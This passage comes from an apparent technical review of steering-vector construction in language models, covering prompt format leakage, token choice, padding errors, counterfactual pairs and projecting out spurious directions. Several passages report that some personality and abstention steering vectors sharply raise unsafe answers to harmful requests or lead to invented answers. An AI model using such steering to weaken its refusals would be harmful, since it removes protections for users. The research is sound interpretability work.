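Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give a clearer example of a vector picking up prompt format. They studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals, in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For each relation they wrote 50 prompts in each of three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. Every prompt gives a few examples of the relation, then a new word for the model to pair in the same way.

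They built two kinds of vector, both by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token:

- **Function vectors** use the heads that do most to produce the right answer. To find them, Opiełka and colleagues scrambled the examples so that they no longer shared a relation (house → cold, eagle → small). They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the correct answer's probability rose.
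- **Concept vectors** use the heads that represent a relation in the same way across formats. For each head, Opiełka and colleagues measured the cosine between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They selected the heads whose outputs were most similar when two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format.

The top five heads selected by the two methods did not overlap in any model. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors changed direction much less, although they still contained some information about the format.

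To see how this affects steering, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts with three antonym examples followed by two English-to-French translations, then tried to steer the model back towards antonyms. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49% to the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the tokens whose probability increased most with the antonym vectors.

| Format used for extraction | Function vector | Concept vector |
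|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| Open-ended French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), the beginnings of French antonyms | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start answering an open question in multiple-choice format. The shift towards French was substantial in the larger models but negligible in the smaller ones. Concept vectors avoided most of these side effects, but they steered less strongly when the formats matched and had little effect on prompts that contained no examples of the relation.

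Neither method subtracts a negative set, which limits what the results imply for mean-difference vectors. If the positive and negative prompts use the same template, subtraction should cancel most of what the format contributes. The leak is more of a concern when the positives and negatives use different formats.

Function vectors for the same relation could share a representation of that relation even if they are nearly orthogonal across formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90, even though most pairs involved different relations. If each vector is the sum of a format part and a relation part orthogonal to it, the format part makes up about 90% of the squared length. Even if the other 10% were identical in every format, two vectors for the same relation would have a cosine of only about 0.1 across formats. Subtracting each format's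 average over all seven relations before comparing vectors across formats would show whether a common part remains.

### Before the answer or after it

The token can matter as much as the template. Ye, Ran and colleagues (*Where Steering Signals Come From*, 2026) varied the source of the activations but kept the steering procedure the same. They steered Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards 20 targets: 11 everyday subjects such as cats or coffee, seven styles such as angry or full of emoji, refusing every request, and talking nonsense. They computed each vector from 16 source prompts. A steered answer counted as a success if a judge model found that it showed the target and was still readable.

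Ye and colleagues read activations from a prompt asking for the behaviour, from that prompt with an answer, or from the answer alone. They used either the last token's activation or the mean over all tokens. The first column of results averages over the three models and up to five ways of computing a vector, and the second covers only the mean-difference method on Gemma.

| Source text | Tokens read | All models and methods | Mean difference, Gemma |
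|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | last | 0.476 | 0.767 |
| Prompt only | mean | 0.333 | 0.643 |
| Prompt and answer | last | 0.248 | 0.637 |
| Prompt and answer | mean | 0.426 | 0.786 |
| Answer only | last | 0.216 | 0.496 |
| Answer only | mean | 0.198 | 0.324 |

Reading activations at the last token of the prompt worked best on average, while reading them from the answer alone worked worst, even though the answer contains the behaviour. Ye and colleagues argue that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, not what it has already written. These scores are inflated because they use the best layers and strength for each vector. But when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, the prompt's last token still scored 0.20 to 0.29 higher than the mean of the answer, depending on the model.

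Their explanation for the mixed results with answer tokens is that an answer can contain both kinds of state. Halfway through an angry reply, the model has already written angry text and is about to write more, so averaging over the reply captures some preparation for the rest. A one-word answer leaves nothing to continue, and on 16 tasks with such answers, including antonyms and capital cities, sources that stopped before the answer steered far better than sources that included it.

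However, that comparison changes more than the token where activations are read. The sources that stopped before the answer also had an instruction, worked examples or both, while the others contained only a word and its answer, such as "big" and "small". Some of the advantage may come from telling the model what the task was.

Ye and colleagues also computed a direction from states just before the behaviour and removed it from vectors computed from the prompt and answer. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. The two sources therefore share a useful component, but that component may not be preparation. The removed direction was a strong steering direction for the same target, so removing it should weaken any vector that works.

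The results for individual targets also don't fully match the theory. For mean-difference vectors on Gemma, the prompt's last token wasn't the best source for any of the four groups of targets. Steering towards everyday subjects worked better with vectors read from the last token of a prompt with its answer (0.847 against 0.709), by which point the model had already mentioned the subject, but vectors from that position almost never produced refusals (0.037 against 0.537). The prompt's last token is a sensible default because it worked reasonably well for all four groups, but it is worth comparing with an average that includes the answer.

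The state just before an answer also has a drawback, since it can contain a push towards one specific next token. One example is the letter effect, which Gao and colleagues found there but hardly at all at the end of the scenario. In some of Ye and colleagues' prompts, the answer stops just before the word "dog". A vector from that position may promote the word more than the concept, and a judge that looks for mentions of dogs wouldn't detect the difference.

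Other papers choose tokens differently. *Behavioral Couplings* reads activations only at the response tokens, excluding the system prompt and the question, but attention can still carry the instruction's content into the response. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* matches each positive activation with its nearest negative one before subtracting, because an activation reflects both its own token and the context. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) adds a prefix that evokes the concept and reads the activation at the token that attends most to the prefix. That activation may strongly encode the concept, but it could also strongly encode the prefix's wording.

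### What tail subtraction removes

Ye and colleagues got their best results from prompts with an instruction, three worked examples, and a final question whose answer stops just before the behaviour would appear. The unfinished answer might be "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at "my" reflects the instruction and examples, but also the question, the chat format and the unfinished sentence.

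Tail subtraction removes this local content. It runs the final question and unfinished answer again without the instruction and examples, then subtracts the second activation from the first:

$$\tilde a = a(\text{instruction, examples, tail}) - a(\text{tail})$$

The two activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 in Qwen, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.55 in Llama, so the local content is considerable. Subtracting it improved steering in all three models.

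| Model | Mean of positives | Positives minus ordinary negatives | Tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

The ordinary mean difference is a rather weak baseline here. Gemma scored 0.601 with it but 0.767 and 0.786 with the simpler sources in the previous table, so the improvement over a good ordinary vector may be smaller than it looks.

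Tail subtraction also creates a new imbalance because the instruction and examples appear on only one side. The vector may therefore encode the presence of an instruction, a longer conversation and the style of the examples. Ordinary negatives have a neutral instruction and neutral examples, which should cancel much of this, but their unfinished answers differ from the positive ones. A better-balanced design would put the same question and unfinished answer on both sides, preceded by target examples on one side and neutral examples of similar length on the other. Ye and colleagues measured success and readability but not off-target shifts, so the higher scores don't show that tail subtraction produces a vector with fewer spurious features.

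### Reading the wrong token by accident

Some contamination comes from code that mistakenly reads activations at the wrong token. Instruction-tuned models wrap each message in a chat template, which adds special tokens to mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the number of these tokens differs between models, which can change the best position for extraction. Software also adds padding tokens to shorter prompts to process them in a batch. If the padding is on the right, the last token is padding in all but the longest prompts.

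Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, ran into this problem when they built vectors for whether a model recognises a prompt as a test. Reading activations at a fixed index often captured padding or the end-of-sequence token. They instead read at the closing bracket of the answer, as in "(A)", which was the third token from the end in Gemma 3 and Llama-3 and the second in Phi-3.

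Reading activations at a padding token by mistake is easy to miss because the code still produces a vector, and a padding token after the text can carry information from that text. This error can also create a length confound. If the positive texts are longer, the token index may fall on words in the positives and on padding in the negatives, so the vector partly represents the difference between text and padding.

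Locating tokens relative to the prompt's structure is safer than using a fixed index for the whole batch. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) counts some positions forward from the start of the chat template and others backward from the end of the prompt, so each position refers to the same special token regardless of the prompt's length.

### Choosing a template and a token

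1. Use the same template on both sides, and make it resemble the prompts on which the vector will operate. If an instruction defines the behaviour, give the negative side an instruction of similar length and form.
2. Start with the last token before the response. For a style that continues throughout a reply, also try an average that includes the response. Choose between them on separate validation questions.
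3. Locate the token by its role in the template, then print the token at that position for every example. Check that there is no padding, and that the positives and negatives have the same kind of token there. Repeat this for each new model.
4. Build a second vector from the same examples in a reworded template, reading at the equivalent token. A low cosine is a reason to investigate, especially if two halves of the data agree closely within each template.
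5. Steer with both vectors on the same questions and compare the effects question by question, since similar averages can hide opposite effects.
6. Steer in a format that neither template used. Brackets, answer letters, a change of language or phrases from the instruction are signs that the vector contains part of its template. If they appear, change either the template or the token, but not both at once, so that the cause is clear.

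## Building balanced and counterfactual pairs

Most spurious features get into a steering vector when someone chooses or writes the examples, so that is also the easiest stage at which to keep them out. A researcher can list the unintended differences that might exist between the two sides, measure them, and choose a remedy for each one that matters.

### Finding the differences

The list of features to balance between the two sides of each pair should begin with the source of each side, because texts from different datasets, authors, models or prompts will differ in unplanned ways. *AutoLexSteer* mentions length, syntax, answer format, shared vocabulary and task framing. The list should also include answer letters, option order, sentiment, layout, topic and the model's answer probabilities.

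A short script can count tokens, bullet points, letters and option positions on each side of the dataset. A classifier can score sentiment, and a language model can label topics. Other differences can be found by training a simple classifier to guess which side a text comes from, using only how often each word appears, and then checking which words it relies on. If "unfortunately" strongly predicts the honest side of an honesty dataset, the honest answers probably contain more bad news.

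Some imbalances are too small to be worth fixing. In the additive formula from the first section, a feature contributes its imbalance times its displacement, and both can be estimated from the data. For length, the displacement is estimated as the mean activation of the long negative examples minus that of the short negative examples, and the imbalance is the difference between the positive and negative examples' shares of long texts. If the product is a tiny fraction of the steering vector, matching lengths will change the vector very little. The length component could still affect the output more than its size suggests, as the answer letter did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

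### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Features it can reach | Cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise | those the researcher sets, such as letters, option order and template | almost nothing | chance imbalances |
| Show both orders | the same | two or more runs per question | a model that responds more strongly in one letter |
| Match | measured features that vary on both sides | discarded examples | unmeasured features |
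| Stratify | the same | a noisier vector | unmeasured features, differences within each group |
| Rewrite | anything a writer can change | writing and checking | traces of the rewriting |

Showing both orders is usually better than randomising, as in the answer-letter example, but the number of versions grows quickly. With two option orders, three templates and two sets of labels, every question needs 12 versions.

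Randomising can also balance features nobody has thought of, an advantage the table leaves out. If a team decides at random which questions in a pool get a polite answer and which get a blunt one, the topics and difficulty of the questions will balance on average, whether or not anyone measured them. Writing both kinds of answer to every question is better still, since the questions are then identical on the two sides.

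Matching and stratifying work on existing texts, but only if the positive and negative examples overlap somewhat on the spurious feature. If every positive answer has a bullet list and no negative answer does, no pair can be matched on that feature, so someone has to rewrite one side or collect new examples.

### A stratified example

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative answers, and 80% of the positives but only 20% of the negatives are long. The target behaviour shifts the activation by 2.0 in one direction, and being long shifts it by 2.5 in a perpendicular direction.

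| Group | Answers | Shift along target | Shift along length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, long | 80 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Positive, short | 20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Negative, long | 20 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Negative, short | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The average length shift is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 for the positives and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 for the negatives. The pooled vector therefore has a length component of 1.5 and a target behaviour component of 2.0, which gives it a cosine of 0.8 with the target direction.

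Stratifying means taking the difference within each length group first and then averaging the two differences, as Lu did with correctness and self-judgement:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu^{+}_{\text{long}} - \mu^{-}_{\text{long}}) + (\mu^{+}_{\text{short}} - \mu^{-}_{\text{short}})\right]$$

The length shift is the same on both sides of each group, so the stratified vector contains 2.0 of the target and no length.

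As with the reweighted conflicting pairs earlier, giving 20 answers as much total weight as 80 makes the vector about as noisy as an ordinary mean difference from 64 answers per side. Matching makes the vector even noisier, since there are only enough answers for 20 long pairs and 20 short ones.

The groups also have to be narrow. If "long" means anything over 200 tokens, the long positives might average 400 tokens and the long negatives 300, so that group still contributes a length difference. More groups help until some contain only positive or only negative examples. Three levels of length, three of sentiment and two of layout already make 18 groups. With several features, it can be easier to fit a linear regression that predicts the activation from the behaviour and all the measured features. The coefficient for the behaviour is the steering vector, provided the features' effects are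 roughly additive.

### When the behaviour differs between groups

The example assumes that the behaviour shifts the activation in the same way in long and short texts. It may not. Write $d_L$ for the behaviour's displacement in long texts, $d_S$ for its displacement in short ones, and $\ell$ for the displacement that length causes in negative texts. The pooled vector is then

$$0.8\,d_L + 0.2\,d_S + 0.6\,\ell$$

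and the stratified one is $0.5\,d_L + 0.5\,d_S$. Stratifying removes the length term and stops the long texts from dominating, but it also averages two displacements that may have little in common.

If the displacements in long and short texts point the same way and differ only in size, averaging them does limited damage. With displacements of 3.0 in long texts and 1.0 in short ones, the average of 2.0 is too strong for short texts and too weak for long ones. If the displacements are instead at right angles and each has a length of 2.0, their average has a length of only 1.41 and a cosine of 0.71 with each. Half of the average's squared length is perpendicular to the displacement for either kind of text.

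The groups' vectors are therefore worth comparing before they are averaged. Noise alone lowers their cosine similarity, so the right benchmark is the cosine similarity between vectors computed from two random halves of the same group. If the groups do differ, researchers can use either a separate vector for each or an average weighted towards the kind of text the vector will be used on.

### True and false statements, with and without "not"

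Research on truth provides a real example of a direction that changes with a second factor. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran Llama 2 models on simple true and false statements that place a city in a country. They then inserted "not" into each statement, which reverses its truth but keeps nearly all the words the same.

In statements without "not", truth coincides with what Marks and Tegmark call close association. For example, "Beijing is in China" is true, and Beijing and China are closely associated. Negation reverses this relationship, so "Beijing is not in China" is false although the two are still closely associated. A true-minus-false vector from the plain statements can therefore contain association as well as truth, and one from the negated statements can contain truth with the association reversed.

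Negation can also reverse the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that Llama-2-70B gives it. For statements about cities, the correlation is 0.85 when they are plain and −0.63 when they are negated. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, it goes from 0.95 to −0.89. Inserting one word thus produces conflicting examples, in which the true answer is the unlikely one. Yu and colleagues had to search for such examples.

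In the early layers of Llama-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false plain statements is opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions then rotate to roughly right angles, and in later layers they line up. Marks and Tegmark found a similar change with model size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separate in the same direction. A vector built from only one of these templates could point the wrong way for the other.

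Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this observation into a formula. They model the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the dataset's mean activation, $\tau_{ij}$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is +1 if the dataset's statements are affirmative and −1 if they are negated. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while $t_P$ reverses for negated ones.

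The true-minus-false difference is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. Their average is $2t_G$, so crossing truth with negation cancels $t_P$. The dot product of the two differences has the sign of $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$, which would account for the three stages Marks and Tegmark found across layers. The differences oppose each other when $t_P$ is longer, are at right angles when $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long, and agree in direction when $t_G$ is longer.

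Bürger and colleagues tested the model on Llama-3-8B with six topics, fitting the directions on five and testing on the sixth. The general direction separated true from false with an AUROC near 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The other direction had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones, so it ranked the negated ones almost perfectly backwards. The general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German statements, none of which they had used for fitting. They found a similar pair of directions in five other models.

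The term $\mu_i$ gives each dataset its own mean, so the fit compares true statements with false ones on the same topic, as stratifying by topic would.

Most of this evidence concerns detecting truth, and a direction that detects a concept may steer poorly. But the same design works for any behaviour with a nuisance factor that a writer can vary independently. For politeness, with sentiment as the nuisance factor, the four groups would be polite good news, polite bad news, blunt good news and blunt bad news.

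### What a counterfactual pair is

Stratifying and crossing only control for features on the list. The two examples in a counterfactual pair differ only in the factor that defines the target behaviour, so the pair also cancels features that nobody listed.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) defined the idea formally, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) summarises their definition. A concept has two values, such as male and female or English and French. A counterfactual pair is two possible next tokens, $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$, that differ only in that value, such as "king" and "queen" for gender.

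Their definition of a concept's direction also makes precise what it means to have no off-target shifts. Moving along the direction should make one value of the concept more likely and leave other concepts alone. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the second condition as

$$\Pr(z \mid \ell + \alpha\bar\ell_m) = \Pr(z \mid \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's representation of the text so far, $\bar\ell_m$ is the direction for concept $m$, and $z$ is some other concept. The condition makes sense only for concepts that can vary independently. A text can be polite and short or polite and long, so a politeness vector should leave length alone, but the same isn't true of a thoroughness vector.

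Word pairs don't exist for every behaviour. *Toward a Flexible Framework* gives truthfulness as an example, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't naturally extend to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious opposite. A single pair can also fit several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also chess pieces. Adding "uncle" and "aunt" rules out the chess reading, so varied pairs help define the concept as well as reduce noise.

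For steering, researchers usually extend the idea to whole prompts or answers. The benefit comes from having the same material on both sides, not from subtracting within each pair, since the average of the pair differences equals the difference of the two averages. Keeping the pairs together still lets researchers inspect each difference and find any that look odd.

### Filling a slot in a shared template

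*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) builds pairs of counterfactual prompts for three reasons that a model should decline to answer. The prompts in each pair share a template with a slot, and the content of the slot determines whether the model should answer. The last column of this table is an interpretation of the paper's examples.

| Reason to abstain | Model should abstain | Model should answer | What else differs |
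|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | when the film *Casino Royale* came out | when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out | length, presence of a year |
| Missing knowledge | who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel | who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* | style of the title |
| Harmful request | a tutorial on picking a front-door lock | a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan | topic |

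Itai and colleagues used a language model, Kimi-K3, to build the pairs. The model first collected replacement phrases, such as fictional names or harmless tasks, from a second dataset. It then turned each original question into a template and filled the slot with a replacement of the same type. Rule-based checks removed pairs that had changed too much or still contained placeholders. Finally, Kimi-K3 checked whether each remaining pair met a list of conditions, for example that the invented entity doesn't exist and that nothing else in the question had changed.

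They computed each direction from 64 pairs, scaled it to length 1, and added or subtracted it in Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers. For comparison, they computed directions from 64 positive and 64 negative prompts taken separately from existing datasets. For the harmful-request direction, the prompts were harmful instructions from AdvBench and ordinary ones from Alpaca.

Steering in the middle layers changed how often the model abstained for each of the three reasons, while random vectors had no clear effect. At the same strength, the slot-based directions consistently had larger effects than the separately sourced ones. We would expect this if the separately sourced directions are more contaminated by differences between datasets. All the directions have length 1, so a larger component for those differences means a smaller one for the behaviour.

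However, the test gave the slot-based directions an advantage. Itai and colleagues evaluated both kinds of direction on 128 new pairs for each reason, which also came from the slot procedure. The slot-based directions may partly encode what Kimi-K3's replacements have in common, which would help only on these pairs. Testing both kinds of direction on both kinds of prompt would settle this. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested prompts from other sources.

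The judge model only checked whether each answer was an abstention, so a larger effect on abstention doesn't mean fewer off-target shifts. A vector that also made answers shorter or less accurate would have scored just as well.

Some effects did carry over from one reason to another. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model's answer to a question about who played a fictional film character changed from "I don't know" to an invented actress. At the layers where the directions worked best, the cosine was 0.19 between the harmful-request and missing-knowledge directions, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harmful requests.

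This overlap more likely comes from the model itself than from the rewriting. For ambiguity and missing knowledge, Kimi-K3 wrote the prompts on which the model should abstain, but for harmful requests it wrote the ones that the model should answer. A component for "rewritten by Kimi-K3" would therefore have opposite signs in the missing-knowledge and harmful-request directions and would lower their cosine, yet this pair has the highest cosine. Itai and colleagues also describe work by Son and colleagues (2026), who used sets of four prompts in a common template and found a large shared component in refusals for safety and for lack of knowledge.

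### Pairs that differ in one word

The smallest possible edit changes one word. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs per concept, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", all written in a fixed template. The subject changes from pair to pair, but the two sentences in each pair have the same length, syntax and topic.

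They read the activation at the last word, which raises the same problem as reading it at an answer letter. Every positive activation comes from the word "happy" and every negative one from "sad", so the vector includes the difference between those two words. Swapping the words between the sides would not help, because it would also swap the concept. Using several words for each side, such as "cheerful" and "gloomy", would reduce the effect. Another option is to read the activation at the full stop, as Marks and Tegmark did. When they read it at the last word, statements sometimes clustered by that word, for example "China", whether or not they were true.

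There is some evidence that these vectors contain more than the word. Zeng and colleagues also added them while three models were generating images. In UniAR, an 8-billion-parameter model, steering the middle layers with vectors from text had, on average, 84% of the effect of steering with vectors from images. But a model that turns words into pictures might respond to the word alone, so this doesn't show how much of each vector represents the concept.

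Two prompts can share almost every word and still not form a clean contrast. In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) used 110 questions from BBQ, a social-bias dataset, to build a vector against bias. Both copies of a question have the same context and options and differ only in the final answer letter. In one example, two people of different ages have a meeting and the question asks who forgot about it. The unbiased copy ends in B, for "Not enough information", and the biased copy ends in C, for the older person.

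The letter can therefore enter the vector unless the options appear in balanced orders. Reordering the options doesn't remove a second confound, between fairness and declining to choose. Li, Fan and colleagues took all their pairs from ambiguous contexts, in which the unbiased answer is always that the information is missing. They found cosines above 0.90 between their vectors for different kinds of bias, such as age and religion, and saw this as a sign that the model represents fairness uniformly. A general push towards "Not enough information" would produce the same agreement. Including BBQ questions whose context gives the answer would separate fairness from declining to choose.

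### Matched sentences that still weakened refusals

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 sentence pairs for each of the Big Five personality traits and matched each pair for length, topic and syntax. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with the resulting vectors and measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. Without a persona, the rate was 3.3%.

A system prompt describing a very conscientious person raised the rate only to 5.4%, but steering towards conscientiousness raised it to 77.2%. The conscientiousness vector points away from the model's refusal direction more strongly than any other trait's vector. Matching the sentences didn't prevent a large off-target effect.

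Some of this is probably general damage to the model. Steering in the opposite direction, towards carelessness, also raised the unsafe rate, to 29.5%, which simply moving along the refusal direction wouldn't do. The steering was also strong, adding a vector of length 1 at each of eight layers. For comparison, Bhandari and Wade measured an average activation size of about 9 in the same model. But Li, Yang and colleagues found that some personas still reversed their safety ranking at a quarter of the strength, so strength can't explain the whole effect.

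Sentiment could explain part of the rest, because it isn't one of the features they matched. Descriptions of conscientious people tend to be more approving than descriptions of careless ones. This table sorts the unsafe rates under steering by which end of each trait people usually view more favourably.

| Trait | More favourable end | Less favourable end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 81.0% (high) | 40.7% (low) |
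| Conscientiousness | 77.2% (high) | 29.5% (low) |
| Agreeableness | 72.3% (high) | 45.3% (low) |
| Neuroticism | 62.5% (low) | 8.7% (high) |
| Extraversion | 48.0% (high) | 62.5% (low) |

The favourable end has the higher rate for four of the five traits. This fits the case Braun cites, in which steering towards positive sentiment made a model refuse less. Sentiment as the explanation is only a guess from five traits, and the model may instead represent these traits in a way that overlaps with refusal. Rebuilding the vectors from pairs that also match in sentiment would test the guess, for instance by including conscientious people whose carefulness irritates others.

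### Filtering pairs automatically

*AutoLexSteer* generates its pairs with GPT-4o and discards most of them. Each side is a list of clues to a word, as in a guessing game. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", both lists might contain "money" and "finance", while only one contains "teller" and only the other "bonds". Starting from 500 pairs of lists, four filters leave about 130:

1. A rule-based filter drops pairs that give away the answer, use vague clues such as "thing", or differ in length by more than two tokens.
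2. GPT-4o checks each pair against six yes-or-no conditions, including whether the two lists are balanced.
3. A probe tries to tell the positive lists from the negative ones by their activations, and pairs that it can't separate well drop out.
4. A final filter merges near-duplicates.

The third filter doesn't distinguish intended differences from spurious ones. A pair with a spurious difference may be easier to separate than a clean pair, and so more likely to pass. The filter is useful for removing pairs with no clear contrast, but only after other checks have dealt with the confounds.

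The paper also applies the method to refusal and honesty in Llama-3.1-8B and compares it with CAA vectors. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 2. On prompts where refusal was appropriate, the filtered vector scored 1.66 and the CAA vector 1.36. On harmless, unrelated prompts, the filtered vector scored 0.28 and the CAA vector 0.58, compared with 0.08 without steering. The pattern for honesty was similar, with the filtered vector scoring 0.30 on unrelated prompts and the CAA vector 0.62.

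These results are encouraging because they include a direct measurement of an off-target shift. They don't show that filtering caused the improvement, since the two vectors also come from different kinds of prompt. Building another vector from the unfiltered lists would separate the two explanations. *AutoLexSteer* describes the results for behaviours as preliminary.

### What can go wrong with constructed pairs

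If a language model rewrites all the texts on one side and none on the other, the rewriting becomes a spurious feature with the largest possible imbalance. The rewritten texts may be smoother, more formal or more repetitive than the originals. One solution is to start half the pairs from positive originals and half from negative ones, so each side has the same number of rewritten texts. Another is to rewrite both sides from a neutral starting point. Zeng and colleagues did this for their image pairs by editing the same picture of a person once to look happier and once to look sadder. They then checked every pair by hand and redid the failures, which were under 5%.

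The checks should also be partly independent of the model that writes the pairs. Itai and colleagues warn that Kimi-K3 both wrote and verified their pairs, so its blind spots could affect both steps. Its checks and the rule-based filter together removed about a quarter of the harmful-request and missing-knowledge pairs, but only one of the 1,200 ambiguity pairs. Ambiguous questions may be easy to write, or the check may have been lenient. It would help to have a second model check the pairs and a person read a random sample. If the person finds no faults in 60 pairs, the true fault rate is probably below 5%.

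Narrow templates are a separate problem. When both sides of a pair share a template, its wording cancels, but the vector then represents the behaviour only as it appears in that template. Itai and colleagues reduce this risk by making a new template from each original question, whereas Zeng and colleagues use one fixed sentence pattern. The opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" in Llama-2-13B show how badly a single pattern can mislead. Using several templates and keeping at least one for testing is an easy precaution.

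Tighter matching can also remove the behaviour along with the confounds. When *AutoLexSteer* moved from words to behaviours, its filter for near-synonyms rejected legitimate clues, such as "truthful" for honesty, and the researchers had to switch it off. A pair can also be so similar that the model barely distinguishes its two sides. Itai and colleagues measured the distance between the two sides' mean activations relative to the spread within each side. This ratio peaked at 2.65 for harmful requests and 1.15 for missing knowledge, but it showed no clear rise in the middle layers for ambiguity, where the edit often only removes a year.

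The high ratio for harmful requests may come partly from the change of topic between picking locks and planning meals. Contrasting picking a lock with fitting one would remove most of the topic difference, but it might also weaken the vector, as happened in the study of topic-matched refusal directions mentioned earlier. It therefore makes sense to build both a loosely and a tightly matched vector, scale them to the same length, and steer with each. If only the loosely matched vector changes refusals, either the topic difference caused the change or the tight pairs left too little of the behaviour to extract. Adding more tight pairs on other topics can help distinguish these explanations, because it reduces the noise without bringing the topic difference back.

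## Removing unwanted components from a finished vector

When rebuilding the dataset isn't possible, a researcher can try to remove the unwanted component from the vector itself. For example, the behaviour may occur only in texts that also have the spurious feature, or the vector may come from someone else.

### Subtracting a known direction

The simplest repair, projecting out, needs a direction $u$ of length 1 that represents the spurious feature. The dot product $u \cdot v$ gives the distance that the steering vector $v$ covers along $u$. Subtracting that much of $u$ leaves a vector at right angles to it:

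$$v' = v - u\,(u \cdot v)$$

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the target behaviour contributes 2.0 along one axis and bullet lists contribute 1.5 along another. The steering vector is then $v = (2.0, 1.5)$, the bullet-list direction is $u = (0, 1)$, and $u \cdot v = 1.5$. Removing the component along $u$ gives $(2.0, 0)$, which keeps the target behaviour's full contribution and none of the bullet lists'.

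Now suppose that the list direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the target, so $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The lists still contribute 1.5 units, which makes the vector $(2.0, 0) + 1.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.9, 1.2)$. Its dot product with $u$ is 2.7, and the repair gives

$$(2.9, 1.2) - 2.7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, -0.96)$$

The repair removed 2.7 units, but lists had added only 1.5. The other 1.2 came from the target behaviour, whose component fell from 2.0 to 1.28. If the cosine between $u$ and the target is $c$, the repair keeps a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the target component. That is 91% at a cosine of 0.3, 64% at 0.6 and 19% at 0.9.

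A gentler repair subtracts only what the dataset added, which is the feature's imbalance times its displacement. The previous section described how to estimate both from the data. In this example, subtracting $1.5u$ gives exactly $(2.0, 0)$. This repair suits someone who wants the behaviour as the model represents it, because it keeps any overlap between that representation and $u$. Projecting out all of $u$ removes the overlap too, which suits someone who doesn't want the vector to move the model along $u$ at all, though *Behavioral Couplings* found that a second behaviour can remain after this projection.

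Both repairs depend on a good estimate of $u$. In the first example, if the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, projecting it out leaves 36% of the list component and adds a new component of 0.72 in an unrelated direction. The examples used to estimate $u$ should all show the target behaviour or all lack it. A list direction computed from helpful answers with lists and unhelpful answers without them would contain helpfulness, and the repair would remove that too. With several spurious features, the researcher should first convert their directions into perpendicular ones that span the same space, because otherwise subtracting the second direction can bring back some of the first.

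### Directions from text without the behaviour

You can also remove a whole subspace without naming the features in it. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for vectors that contrast the boundaries between reasoning steps with the routine work within each step. Boundaries tend to occur at harder or more uncertain points, so the subtraction doesn't fully cancel the effects of the question's subject and difficulty.

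The method runs the model on the questions alone, averages each question's activations over its tokens, finds the few directions that account for most of the activations, and projects them out of the steering vector. The paper calls this a heuristic because the leftover content may not lie exactly in this subspace. The projection could also remove wanted signal. If hard questions already put the model in a more hesitant state, the difficulty direction may overlap with the direction for pausing to reconsider.

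### Using other concepts to find what is shared

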